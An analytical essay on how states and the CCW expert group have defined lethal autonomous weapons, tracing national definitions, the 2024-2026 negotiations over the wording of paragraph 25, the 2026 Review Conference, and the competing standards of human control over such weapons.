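China's position paper of April 2018 (CCW/GGE.1/2018/WP.7) lists five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. China's 2022 *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.6) repeats them almost word for word and proposes to ban systems with "all of the five characteristics".

The table adds the conditions one at a time and shows which of the five weapons among the reference cases still qualify, assuming that a weapon's "task" begins at launch.

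| Condition | Weapons that still qualify |
|---|---|
| Lethality: a sufficient lethal payload and means | All five |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the entire task | Harpy, SMArt 155 and the locked-on missile. Phalanx's crew can order it to hold fire, and a pilot flies the drone |
| No termination: once the weapon has started, nobody can stop it | SMArt 155 and the missile, plus Harpy if its operators have no way to call it off |
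| Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | None. Each weapon attacks only a marked object or one that matches a profile |
| Evolution: it learns by itself and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations | None |

Adding a condition with "and" can only narrow the class, because any weapon that meets all five conditions also meets any four of them. If the task includes choosing where to attack, the second condition already excludes all five weapons, since people always make that choice.

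A simple anti-personnel mine comes closer to China's description than any of the five. It is lethal, needs no operator, can't be stopped once armed and explodes under anyone who steps on it. It fails only the fifth condition, because it doesn't learn. China has not joined the Ottawa Convention, which bans these mines.

The fourth condition, that the weapon is indiscriminate, is also in tension with the fifth, that it learns. An army would let a weapon learn mainly to improve its recognition of targets, which would make it less indiscriminate. A weapon that met both conditions might attack the troops who launched it. The laws of war already prohibit inherently indiscriminate weapons, so banning the class of weapons China defines would add very little to them.

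The problem with China's definition is its choice of conditions, not the requirement that a weapon meet all five. If any one were enough, the definition would cover every rifle, because rifles are lethal. The American definition also joins two conditions, selecting and engaging targets, but both are ordinary parts of an attack, and many existing weapons do both. The AI model in the headquarters only selects targets, so the American definition doesn't cover it.

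China's 2022 paper distinguishes "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which have all five characteristics, from "acceptable" ones. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous but must always remain under human control, and people must be able to suspend them at any time. China would ban the unacceptable weapons and let each country decide how to regulate its acceptable ones. SMArt 155 seems to fit neither category, because nobody can suspend it after firing, but it doesn't kill indiscriminately or evolve.

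The 2022 paper also introduces its list of conditions with "include but not limited to", which would let China ask for a sixth later. The GGE as a whole has not endorsed the fifth condition. Its 2018 report noted only that self-learning and self-evolution needed further study.

### A ban on use but not development

On 13 April 2018 China's delegation told the GGE that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. It stressed that the ban would cover use only (Kania 2018, *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*). States could still develop and stockpile the weapons, as they could with poison gas under the Geneva Protocol of 1925. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018) counted China among 26 states that supported a ban.

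On the same day, the Chinese air force published details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania, an analyst of the Chinese military, takes the two announcements as evidence of what she calls strategic ambiguity. She thinks China may be keeping its freedom to develop such weapons while publicly siding with the states that want a ban. It may also hope to pressure the United States and other democracies, whose citizens are more likely to object to these weapons. She points out that the Chinese military has traditionally treated international law as something to exploit against an adversary. She also notes that a ban on such a narrow class could implicitly legitimize everything outside it.

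Kania also compares the 2018 list with a 2011 Chinese military dictionary, which defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The attack drone with machine vision might well qualify, and the definition doesn't require the weapon to be indiscriminate or impossible to stop. Chinese officers therefore had a broader concept available. This is weak evidence of bad faith, though, because a dictionary explains how people use a term, while a treaty definition determines what a government must give up.

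Some of Kania's own evidence supports a more charitable reading. China's armed forces concentrate control at the top and are reluctant to give even their own officers much independence. Chinese generals may therefore sincerely dislike weapons that nobody can stop or predict, in which case the five conditions describe what they fear.

China's position can also be read as more continuous. *China's position on autonomous weapons* says that China still endorsed a binding instrument in 2018 while proposing a "somewhat narrow" definition. Kania sees a shift, because China's December 2016 paper supported a binding protocol and its April 2018 paper omitted that support. The delegation's announcement a few days later restored much of it. China may have been deliberately keeping several options open, or two parts of its government may have failed to coordinate.

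China's choice of the blinding-laser protocol as a model counts slightly in its favour. China later joined that protocol even though one of its state companies had been advertising a blinding laser, so it has accepted at least one narrow ban that required it to give something up. Its 2022 paper also refers to prohibiting unacceptable weapons without limiting the ban to their use, but this is no real concession as long as no weapon meets all five conditions.

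### Russia's exclusions, and states that preferred not to define

Russia's papers of 2019 (CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.1) and 2022 (CCW/GGE.1/2022/WP.9) define a lethal autonomous weapon as an unmanned technical device, other than ordnance, that is meant to carry out combat and support missions without any involvement of an operator. "Ordnance" means munitions, so the definition excludes shells, missiles and probably loitering munitions. The requirement that no operator be involved could exclude everything else, since somebody always launches a weapon or switches it on. The definition is broad in one respect, because the reference to "support missions" means it could cover a robot that only carries supplies.

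A 2023 Russian paper (CCW/GGE.1/2023/WP.5) covers how the country's armed forces develop and use weapons with AI. A 2024 paper (CCW/GGE.1/2024/WP.2, as listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*) sets out Russia's general approach to the subject. Throughout these years Russia maintained that existing law was sufficient.

The United States did not want to negotiate a definition in Geneva, even though it had one at home. Its *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017, CCW/GGE.1/2017/WP.7) recommended that the GGE identify general characteristics instead. The same paper set out the United States' own definitions.

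Israel has avoided a short formal definition. Its delegates have argued that people always make the decisions, because they design, program and deploy the weapon. If designing a weapon counts as deciding whom it attacks, no weapon is autonomous, since engineers design all of them.

On 7 March 2023 India (2023) asked the GGE's chair to compile the definitions that states had proposed, along with separate elements of definitions. The chair issued a compilation three days later (CCW/GGE.1/2023/CRP.1). Such a list lets delegations compare proposals without committing to any of them. A draft report by the Group of Governmental Experts (2023) that May went further by describing the systems by function, as weapons that can "identify, select, track, and apply force to targets" without further human intervention. This wording was closer to that of the United States and the ICRC than to China's or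 Russia's. From 2024 to 2026 states argued over the details of a functional description.

### Five weapons under six definitions

The table applies six of these definitions to the five weapons. The British and German definitions share a column because they give the same results.

| Weapon | United States (2023) | ICRC | Britain (2017), Germany (2018) | China (2018) | Russia (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
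| Phalanx | In | In | Out | Out | Unclear |
| Harpy | In | In | Out | Out | Unclear |
| SMArt 155 | Unclear | In | Out | Out | Out |
| Missile locked on before firing | Out | Out | Out | Out | Out |
| Attack drone with machine vision | Unclear | Unclear | Out | Out | Out |

It is unclear whether the Russian definition covers Phalanx, because its crew switch it on and then watch it. If watching counts as involvement, the definition excludes it. Whether the definition covers Harpy depends on the meaning of "ordnance". Harpy has a built-in warhead and destroys itself when it strikes, like a missile, but it also flies and searches like an unmanned aircraft.

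Under the American definition, though not the ICRC's, whether the SMArt 155 shell counts as autonomous depends on what the gun crew know. If scouts have reported a particular group of tanks and nothing else is likely to be near it, the shell is like a homing missile fired at a chosen target, so it is semi-autonomous. If the crew fire at a wood where they only expect to find vehicles, the shell selects the target, so it is autonomous.

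The attack drone counts as an autonomous weapon under the American and ICRC definitions only if its software can switch to a truck that nobody marked. The American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon also refers to intention, so the Pentagon might still classify the drone as semi-autonomous if the switch were a malfunction. The Russian definition excludes the drone either way, because a pilot flew it for most of the mission.

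### How well the definitions fit the arsenals

China's definition excludes several of its own weapons. China bought Harpys from Israel in the 1990s and has since displayed a similar weapon of its own, the ASN-301. Its warships carry automatic defence guns comparable to Phalanx. None of these weapons meets the five conditions, but neither does any American or Israeli weapon in the table. A government that wanted to restrict only its rivals would have looked for wording that covered Phalanx but not the ASN-301. These exclusions therefore support the charge that China sought credit for a ban that would have required it to give up nothing, but they don't suggest that China was trying to disarm anyone else.

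Britain's ships carry Phalanx, and its Brimstone missile can search an area for armoured vehicles after launch. Under the 2011 and 2017 definitions, ministers could still truthfully say that Britain had no autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. But the timing suggests that the definition was not written for this purpose. The Ministry of Defence wrote the first version in a note about unmanned aircraft, three years before the Geneva talks began, and the delegation seems simply to have reused it there. Britain also dropped the definition while it still had these weapons, which counts against a purely strategic explanation, although having no definition leaves the ministry at least as free as before.

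The suspicion that a state chose its definition to protect its own weapons is somewhat stronger for Germany. The parties that formed its government in March 2018 had promised to work for a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons beyond human control. A month later, the German delegation called self-awareness indispensable to autonomy. Under that definition, the government could keep its promise without giving up its SMArt 155 shells or MANTIS, a gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and shells. No published record shows that anyone chose the self-awareness condition for this reason. Germany had stopped relying on the condition by 2022 but kept the shells.

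The United States doesn't fit the simple charge that military powers define autonomous weapons narrowly to exclude their own. It has the most powerful armed forces of any state in the talks, yet its definition is one of the broadest and covers its own ship defence guns. This is probably because the definition has mild consequences. An American weapon that meets it needs senior approval at most, whereas Germany and China were defining weapons they proposed to outlaw, and Britain was defining weapons it promised never to build. Governments accept broader definitions when less depends on them. Even a perfectly honest government would do this, because nobody should ban everything the American definition covers.

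American interests are clearer in the directive's exceptions. The 2012 version exempted supervised defence systems on crewed ships and bases from senior review, which suited Phalanx. The 2023 version extended the exemption to systems that defend uncrewed vessels and vehicles, at a time when the US Navy was developing uncrewed ships. There is a reasonable safety argument for the original exemption, since guns like Phalanx shoot at incoming missiles and a slow approval process could leave a crew undefended. That argument is weaker for a ship with nobody on board. The Pentagon can still say that the targets are objects and that an operator must supervise the system.

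Russia's exception for ordnance probably exempts the Lancet, a loitering munition that Russian forces have used heavily in Ukraine. But Russia proposed the exception in March 2019, before it had shown the Lancet in public. It also opposed any new agreement and could block one under the consensus rule, so it had little need for a definition that exempted particular weapons. The exception may have been a precaution in case a text gained support, or it may only reflect a habit of treating munitions and robots as different kinds of equipment.

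Israel, which builds Harpy, had more to lose than most states from a broad definition, but it did not propose a narrow one. It instead treated the people who program and launch a weapon as the ones who decide, which meant it could defend Harpy without asking for an exception.

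## The 2024 to 2026 bargaining over the words of the Geneva text

By 2026 Israel could no longer rely on the argument that people always make the decisions because they design and program the weapon. The Geneva draft stated that a system is not excluded from the characterization of an autonomous weapon merely because a human being designed it, programmed it or determined a set of potential targets. When the GGE began its final week of talks on 31 August, Israel's delegate welcomed this approach and asked only to change the wording on targets. Most other governments had also stopped defending their national definitions and were arguing over single words in a shared text.

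Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, drafted that text and revised it as states commented. Much of the public evidence about the last week comes from United Nations transcripts, which were generated by speech-recognition software and which the UN does not treat as official records. In one transcript, "with lethal force" sometimes appears as "with little force", so quotations from delegates may not be exact.

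### The versions side by side

Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a rolling text of 26 November 2024, updates in March and May 2025, and two revisions of its first part on successive days that September. According to Aurel Sari's *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the November 2024 draft described an "integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Norway's delegate recalled that identifying a target had once been an alternative criterion, and called requiring it as well as selection and engagement "a big concession". The Group's December 2025 text required all three.

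| | December 2025 | June 2026 | Chair's revision, 31 August | Adopted, 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the parts belong together | "functionally integrated combination" | "functionally integrated technological components" | Components "that operate together" | Components "operating together" |
| Ability or purpose | "can" | "can" | "to" | "is capable of" |
| Lethality in the main sentence | Only in the name | Only in the name | "with lethal force" | "in a way that results in loss of life" |
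| A use that kills nobody | Does not exclude the system | Same | Same | Same |
| People set general criteria for targets | Does not exclude the system | Same | Same | Same |
| People determine the specific target | No rule | Excludes the system, and so does determining a "group of targets" | Excludes it only if they also determine "the moment of engagement"; a group must be "specific" | Exclusion kept, with "specific group of targets" |

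Each version also left room for later changes. The December text mentioned only that certain types of systems might be excluded, but by August the draft also mentioned that some might be included.

Many governments would have settled for the June text. On 31 August Brazil, speaking for 39 parties including France, Germany and Pakistan, called it a sufficient basis for negotiations, and Algeria said much the same for the African members. The ICRC (2026) had insisted in a working paper that states must not weaken or narrow paragraph 25. Most of the pressure to narrow it came from governments that neither Brazil nor Algeria spoke for, among them the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. Deciding by consensus helped them, because a government that can do without an agreement can ask for more. When Panama questioned the words "with lethal force", the chair replied that the text would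 not get consensus without them, according to the United Nations transcript.

### "Can", "to" or "designed to"

The June text kept December's capability test, based on the word "can", but Israel and India preferred "designed to". Israel's delegate argued that other CCW protocols define weapons by design, and that design better reflects how an army intends to use a weapon. India's delegate noted that the phrase "primarily designed" in Protocol III had caused disputes, but said that "designed to", without "primarily", would be different. India added that its preference was not a red line.

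China asked for a much narrower test, under which the system's primary purpose had to be killing people. India's and Israel's wording would have covered Phalanx, Harpy and SMArt 155, because their makers designed all three to find and attack targets without further help. It would mainly have excluded weapons that can do more than anyone intended, such as an attack drone that switches to the wrong truck because of a software fault. China's wording would probably have excluded all three systems. SMArt 155, for example, was built to destroy armoured vehicles.

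Switzerland objected that wording about a system's design would shift attention from what the system can do to its "stated design purpose". Ireland called the wording another loophole. Norway's delegate said that design intent was "a very fickle thing to prove", and that most weapons are built to produce a physical effect, which armies then use for various purposes. The chair gave the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved extremely effective against tanks. That example is a stronger objection to China's proposal than to India's, because a gun used against a new kind of target still fires shells, as its designers intended.

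The chair's revision of 31 August then unintentionally reopened the same argument by dropping "can" and referring to components that operate together "to" identify, select and engage a target. India welcomed this as a bridge between "can" and "designed to", and Israel and Greece also preferred it. Ireland warned that people might read "to" as describing a system's intended purpose. Britain objected that the new sentence seemed to describe systems that always use lethal force, while sub-paragraph B covered uses that kill nobody. Russia, the United States and Pakistan also wanted "can" back, which put military powers on both sides of the dispute.

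The adopted words, "is capable of", leave even less room than "can" for a reading based on purpose.

South Africa proposed that the characterization cover systems that can "positively" identify a target, apparently to promote reliability. Norway replied that this would exclude systems too crude to identify anything with confidence, which are the ones that most need rules. A reliability requirement belongs in the rules for using a weapon, because putting it in the definition exempts every weapon that fails it.

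### Lethal force and loss of life

The GGE's mandate concerns "lethal" autonomous weapon systems, but the word had no separate function in the December and June texts. Russia's delegate argued that a characterization that didn't mention death would cover attacks that only damage infrastructure, and would therefore go beyond the mandate. Russia asked for the words "causing death to a person". The United States, India, Israel and South Korea preferred "with lethal force", which the chair adopted in the revision.

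Opponents complained that the laws of war don't define the term, and they also worried about which weapons it would leave out. Panama's delegate asked whether the text would still cover a weapon that cost a civilian a limb but not their life. Belgium's delegate gave the examples of cyber weapons and "less than lethal" weapons, according to the United Nations transcript for 1 September. Norway pointed out that if the test depended on someone dying, nobody could classify a weapon until it had been fired. Ukraine's delegate was less sympathetic to these objections, saying that the laws of war leave many basic notions undefined, including violence, and that people interpret them with common sense.

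Switzerland suggested "with force" and Brazil suggested "physical force". Either wording would have excluded systems such as surveillance sensors without requiring that a weapon be able to kill. The United States preferred to keep "lethal" but was open to dropping it.

South Korea explained how "lethal force" and sub-paragraph B could fit together. A system that "can" engage a target with lethal force meets the main sentence of the definition, and under sub-paragraph B it still counts when a particular attack causes only injury or damage. India had offered to delete sub-paragraph B in return for "lethal force", but the chair treated the two as a package. Pakistan said that they would "stand or fall together".

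The adopted text uses neither phrase. It refers to engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life", which on its own would define the weapon by its effect and comes close to the "lethal consequences" that Russia had suggested. Four days earlier, the chair had argued against describing a result, for the same reason as Norway. The words "is capable of" avoid this problem because they mean the weapon must be able to kill but need not have killed anyone.

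Under a literal reading of Russia's original words, a Harpy attack on an unattended radar might have fallen outside the characterization. But Harpy meets the lethality condition in paragraph 25 because its warhead could kill a radar crew, and Phalanx meets it because its shells could kill a pilot. The condition therefore excludes few weapons that explode or fire projectiles, though it does exclude jammers and perhaps drones that catch other drones in nets. Cyber weapons are harder to classify. If an autonomous program shut down a power station and hospital patients died, states could argue over whether the program had engaged its target in a way that results in loss of life.

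### Where a weapon system ends

An autonomous weapon can consist of separate components, such as a radar, a computer and a launcher in different places that together find and destroy an aircraft. The June text addressed this by requiring the components to be "functionally integrated", a phrase that several governments disliked for different reasons.

Russia wanted the characterization to cover systems whose units for attack, target selection and command are in separate places. It thought "functionally integrated" could achieve this, but wanted to put the phrase before "combination". The US delegate said that the functions themselves had to be integrated, and that the integration didn't have to be functional as opposed to formal. American wording would have made clear that the system as a whole, not any one component, identifies and selects the target. Israel had the opposite concern to Russia's.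 Weapons rely on a great deal of outside information, and Israel feared that the phrase would make the sources of that information parts of the weapon. India worried about civilian research, since most of the components have more peaceful uses than military ones.

Russia wanted a broad characterization even though it opposed any new restriction. It may have had two reasons, though it gave neither. A government that expects to block binding rules loses little by describing the subject broadly, and Russia's wording might also have covered networks that link its rivals' sensors and weapons.

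The chair replaced the phrase about functional integration with "operate together" and said that the meaning was the same. Sari disputes this in EJIL: Talk!, using the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the two are not functionally integrated, but they arguably operate together. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a second may confirm it, and any of several launchers may fire. Which parts make up the weapon can change from one attack to the next, so it may not be possible to identify them in advance. Sari adds that governments might then have to treat sensors and software as parts of a weapon in the legal reviews of new weapons required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the laws of war.

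Sari also suggests that, read literally, a single component might meet the characterization because it is capable of contributing to an attack. That reading is less convincing because the adopted sentence requires the "combination" to be capable of identifying, selecting and engaging, which is close to what the United States had asked for. But the sentence doesn't specify where a combination ends, and Sari's weather station example shows how much the term might cover.

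The December text did not cover the AI model in the headquarters because the model was not functionally integrated with a weapon. Paragraph 25 still does not cover it as long as an officer chooses each target and passes the order on, since a human then intervenes in the selection. If staff removed the officer and connected the model's list directly to armed drones, the model and the drones would operate together, and the combination would probably meet the characterization. Before the chair changed the wording, Australia's delegate had said that the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that only provide information to an autonomous weapon.

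### When people have chosen the specific target

The exclusion clause caused the longest argument. In March 2026 the chair suggested excluding a system when the people planning, deciding on or carrying out an attack choose "the specific target or targets". By June the clause also covered a "group of targets". Brazil's delegate explained that the clause was meant to leave out "fire-and-forget" weapons, which guide themselves after launch. Turkey insisted on keeping all of it. Norway called the June text "a marked step back" from the previous version.

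Pakistan argued that the exclusion undid the sentence before it. Under the first sentence of sub-paragraph A, a system still counts if people have determined only a set of potential targets or their characteristics, but the second sentence excludes a system if people have determined a group of targets. Soldiers usually describe a group by its characteristics, so Harpy's operators, for example, could say they had chosen the group "all radars of this type in this area". The exclusion would then remove the kind of weapon the first sentence was written to keep.

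The ICRC had the same concern about "tanks in general" and wanted the text to refer to a "group of specific targets". Bangladesh, Austria and others agreed. The chair had chosen "specific group of targets" because the ICRC's word order would require people to choose each target in the group individually, which would make the word "group" redundant. Mexico therefore proposed deleting "group".

Norway worked out how the exclusion in the chair's version would apply in practice. It would apply if an operator had chosen an enemy vehicle with a particular number plate, or "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road", even if nobody had singled out each tank. It would not apply if the operator had chosen enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield, because they are not together. That result is strange, since a person has chosen all three. An army could also avoid that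 result by launching three weapons with one target each.

Brazil raised a separate problem about time. A missile reaches its target soon after launch, so the person who fired it has a good idea of the conditions there, but a loitering munition might search for one chosen vehicle for hours or days. An officer could select a truck at an army depot in the morning, and the munition could find it outside a school in the afternoon. Brazil therefore wanted the exclusion to apply only if people also determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement". The chair shortened this to "the moment of engagement", which drew the objections from Turkey, Britain, Singapore and India.

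Israel and China also objected the next morning. Israel's delegate said that what matters is who determines the target, and that people have already made the critical judgment once they have done so. China's delegate pointed out that armies have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War, and that their operators cannot know the exact moment of engagement. China suggested that the moment "may also be taken into account", but not as a condition of the exclusion. Israel's argument is sound for a flight of thirty seconds but much weaker for Brazil's munition, because the judgment that made the attack lawful in the morning may be wrong by the afternoon.

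Singapore offered a compromise under which the personnel would determine the target and "take into account the anticipated circumstances of the attack", and South Korea supported it. Brazil rejected it, fearing that an army could use the exclusion merely by naming a target, even if the conditions of the attack were completely unpredictable.

The clause excluded a system only if people determined both the target and the moment, so adding the second condition narrowed the exclusion. Nigeria and Belgium, which both wanted a broad characterization, seem to have misread the change, because they feared it would exclude more weapons. Turkey's delegate opposed the change but explained its effect correctly.

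Opponents of the change also exaggerated its reach. The exclusion matters only for weapons that meet the main sentence of the definition. A missile that can only follow the tank its operator locked on to does not select a target, so it would have stayed outside the definition whatever the exclusion said about timing. The change would mainly have affected weapons that can search for their own targets but that armies sometimes send against a chosen one.

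### What the chair put on record

Paragraph 25 was not ready when the chair circulated a revised report on 3 September. In the United Nations transcript, the chair asks delegates to leave it alone because "we are still doing some thinking on that". Much of the remaining bargaining took place in informal meetings, so it is hard to tell which government obtained which words, or what it gave in return.

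Shortly before the group adopted its report, the chair returned to a formal session to record several understandings about the paragraph. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said that "is capable of" governs the rest of the sentence, including how the system engages a target. The system's intended purpose and main function make no difference. The group had considered proposals based on either one but had not adopted them.

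The chair also explained that a "specific group of targets" means a grouping that the personnel themselves have determined, such as a particular formation. If they choose only a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the exclusion does not apply. This definition answers Pakistan's objection and closely resembles that of "specific target group" in the Pentagon's 2023 directive. The recorded understandings don't mention timing or circumstances, so they don't settle Brazil's case.

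The table applies the chair's explanation to the six reference cases.

| Case | Result under paragraph 25 | What could have changed it |
|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | In, because the gun selects each missile | China's design wording |
| Harpy | In, because a type of radar is only a category | China's design wording, or treating a type as a "specific group" |
| SMArt 155 | In if the crew only expect vehicles in a wood; out if they fire at a particular column that scouts have found | China's design wording for the first; a strict rule on the moment of engagement for the second |
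| Missile locked on before firing | Out, because it cannot select a target | None of the main proposals |
| Attack drone with machine vision | Out if it can only follow the marked truck; open to dispute if it can switch to another | "Designed to", if nobody meant it to switch |
| AI model in a headquarters | Out while an officer chooses each target | A direct connection to weapons, with no officer in between |

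The exclusion does not cover Phalanx, although Norway's delegate understood that some governments wanted such guns excluded. Czechia had asked for care over missile defences and similar systems that must react within seconds. Norway thought including them would do no harm, because they raise few concerns about human control. Sub-paragraph C would allow states to exempt them later.

Paragraph 25 combines two kinds of test, as SMArt 155 and the drone illustrate. The main sentence depends on what a system can do, but the exclusion depends on how people use it in a given attack, so the same shell can meet the characterization in one attack and fall outside it in another. This works for rules on attacks but is awkward for rules on manufacture or storage, because a shell in a warehouse has no target yet. The December text contained a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and stockpiling autonomous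 weapons that could not be used lawfully. The chair deleted it on 3 September, explaining that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language and that "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion.

### How much the states agreed on

After recording these understandings, the chair asked whether anyone wished to speak, and only Turkey did. Its delegate said the statement would not be about paragraph 25, but then described the paragraph as "descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings". In Turkey's view, the elements as a whole created no new legal obligations, and the word "must" in the text reflected only obligations that each state already had. Turkey also stated for the record that the group's work should not lead to, or form the basis of, a legally binding instrument.

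Turkey thus did not challenge the chair's explanation of the words, but tried to limit what could follow from them. The chair's statement also has limited weight. It binds nobody, though lawyers could cite it as evidence of what the drafters meant if a later treaty copied the paragraph.

Sari calls the formula a mixed success that leaves important questions for future negotiations, in an analysis whose full title poses "Consensus Without Agreement" as a question. Norway similarly described the relation between the two sentences of sub-paragraph A as "constructive ambiguity", and Ireland thought it futile to seek a watertight characterization before negotiations. Sari's phrase fits the outcome on the boundaries of a networked system, where Russia and Israel accepted the same two words after asking for opposite things.

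It fits the choice between capability and design less well. States had argued openly about that choice, and the adopted text reflects one side's position. China did not challenge the chair's account when invited to, though it may only have seen no need to object to a working description. The United States has a broad definition at home, so it had little reason to resist one here.

Agreement was also easier because little depended on the paragraph, and a government could accept its wide description while still opposing new restrictions. Pakistan's delegate noted that a characterization does not "prohibit anything, permit anything or impose any obligation". The following week, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute and that important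 paragraphs had disappeared. At the same meeting, Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions on autonomous weapons, and said the weapons could reduce harm to civilians in war.

### The Review Conference

The GGE asked the Review Conference to endorse its set of elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. The conference opened on 16 November 2026. The seven states that led the push for a binding protocol wanted to negotiate it within one year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. The talks on a treaty mandate collapsed shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November, after an all-night session.

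Reports differ over who was responsible. Bot Mutiny and *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) name Russia. Jurist also names the United States, and reports that it favoured voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law was enough. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) adds Israel, on thinner evidence. The accounts are compatible, because a single objection is enough to block a decision under consensus. Once Russia had refused, other governments that disliked the idea of a treaty had no need to block it themselves, so the way the talks ended doesn't reliably show how many such governments there were.

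The number of supporters is also uncertain. A Stop Killer Robots headline, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, presents all 98 as supporters, but Jurist describes the same 98 as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. A government that is open to talks may still reject the resulting treaty.

The mandate for 2027 and 2028 goes one step further than the last. The GGE is to "elaborate" the instrument itself, not only its "elements", again by consensus. It will then recommend whether the result should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

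Paragraph 25 gives the drafters a starting point, but sub-paragraph C allows any government to reopen it. Norway had argued in August for a broad text, saying that states can narrow a characterization later more easily than they can widen it. That ease of narrowing may also be the main threat to the paragraph. If the paragraph becomes the scope definition of a binding protocol, the governments that lost the argument over design will have a stronger reason to reopen it, and any one of them will be able to hold up the agreement.

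## Human control as a standard that states can stretch

Paragraph 25 covers Harpy in most attacks, but this doesn't restrict Israel unless another paragraph sets requirements for Harpy's operators. If a person had to approve each strike, Israel could no longer use Harpy as its engineers intended. But if the rule required only appropriate human judgment, Israel could point to the officers who choose the search area and load the types of radar signal Harpy will target. A government that fails to keep a weapon out of the definition can still protect it by weakening the requirement.

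Paragraphs 35 to 38 of the GGE's draft report set out what people must do when they use an autonomous weapon. According to the United Nations transcript for the morning of 1 September 2026, Brazil's delegate thought the strength of these paragraphs would determine whether the report contributed anything to regulating the weapons. Delegates could choose from three established phrases for the human role, none of which has an agreed meaning.

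### Three phrases for the human role

The British campaign group Article 36 popularized "meaningful human control" in 2013, and most campaigners still use the phrase. According to the United Nations transcript for 2 September, Stop Killer Robots told the GGE that users must have an adequate working understanding of a weapon and sufficiently limit its operation and effects. Human Rights Watch (2026) adds that only a human should be able to change the weapon's targets and mission, and that people must be able to deactivate it.

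The American phrase comes from Directive 3000.09, which requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States has explained in papers for the GGE that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible, and that exercising judgment over force doesn't require manual control of the weapon. Under this reading, a commander could make every necessary judgment before launch.

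The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 used the compromise phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It listed measures that states "should" take to ensure this, such as limits on how long an attack lasts and how many targets a weapon may engage by itself. Sweden's delegate recalled that many governments already saw the phrase as a retreat from "meaningful human control".

| Standard | What a commander has to do | Reference cases that fail |
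|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control, as campaigners use it | Understand the weapon, limit its targets, area, time and number of attacks, and be able to step in | Harpy on a long search over a wide area; the drone if it can switch to another truck; the AI model if an officer has only seconds for each name |
| Appropriate levels of human judgment | Use the weapon with care and within the law, its safety rules and the rules of engagement | None as designed; the drone if it switches because of a fault that testing should have caught |
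| Context-appropriate human judgement and control | Have a person assess the law, set similar limits, stop the weapon from changing its own mission, and have a way to deactivate it or make it destroy itself | The drone if it can switch; Harpy if its operators set loose limits |

No government has published a list of weapons that fail these standards, so the last column is a matter of judgment. Phalanx, the locked-on missile and SMArt 155 probably pass all three. Nobody can stop a SMArt submunition, but it falls for such a short time that the gun crew's judgment should still be valid when the submunition fires. Two of the standards apply only to weapon systems, so the AI model fails only the campaigners' standard, and only if that standard covers advice as well as weapons.

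### Whether "human" applies to "control"

The June 2026 draft required "human judgment and control" and stated that this did not imply constant direct human control. In August the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead, along with a new sentence under which people exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determine from an attack's anticipated effects that it will comply with the laws of war.

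The order matters because "human" describes both nouns in the first version but only judgment in the second. The US delegate said the group had never agreed on the term "human control", and that weapons had contained automated controls for decades. SMArt 155's self-destruct mechanism is one example. Israel's delegate argued that people could easily read the old phrase as requiring ongoing human control of the weapon, according to the United Nations transcript for that afternoon.

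Portugal feared that the new word order would allow control with no human involved. Pakistan's delegate said that it suggested a machine could control itself, although only people decide how large an area a weapon may search and for how long. Egypt thought a state might claim to comply by relying on technical mechanisms alone. These objections are fair, but the Americans also had a point, because a self-destruct mechanism built by engineers limits a weapon's effects without anyone operating it.

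The term "indirectly" may have mattered more than the word order. Under paragraph 25, Israel's argument about designers and programmers is not a reason to exclude a weapon, but Israel could reuse the argument to show that a weapon was under control. Its delegate said people might exercise judgment through system design, operational parameters, mission planning and the decision to activate. Czechia took a similar view and included legal review and testing, but insisted that the legal assessment itself must not be delegated to another machine.

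Ireland tried to limit this. Its version accepted indirect control, but people would have to keep both the judgment needed to determine whether the weapon's effects would be lawful and the ability to act on it "throughout the operation of the system". Ireland wanted to prevent a single decision before activation from replacing human judgment indefinitely.

Singapore objected that nobody could meet this requirement in air defence, where an incoming missile leaves the crew only seconds. Germany liked most of the Irish text but suggested dropping "throughout the operation of the system", because people might take it to mean constant oversight. Norway read the phrase more narrowly, to mean that if the law requires a new judgment at some point during an attack, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that point. It proposed adding a reference to reassessment when circumstances change.

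Brazil's example of a loitering munition sent after one particular truck shows the difference. Under the chair's August sentence, the officer's assessment at launch might be enough, however much had changed by the time the munition found the truck. Under Norway's version, the army would need some way to act on a new assessment, such as a radio link, or a time limit short enough that no new assessment was needed. Singapore's objection is weak here, because a munition that flies for hours leaves plenty of time to intervene.

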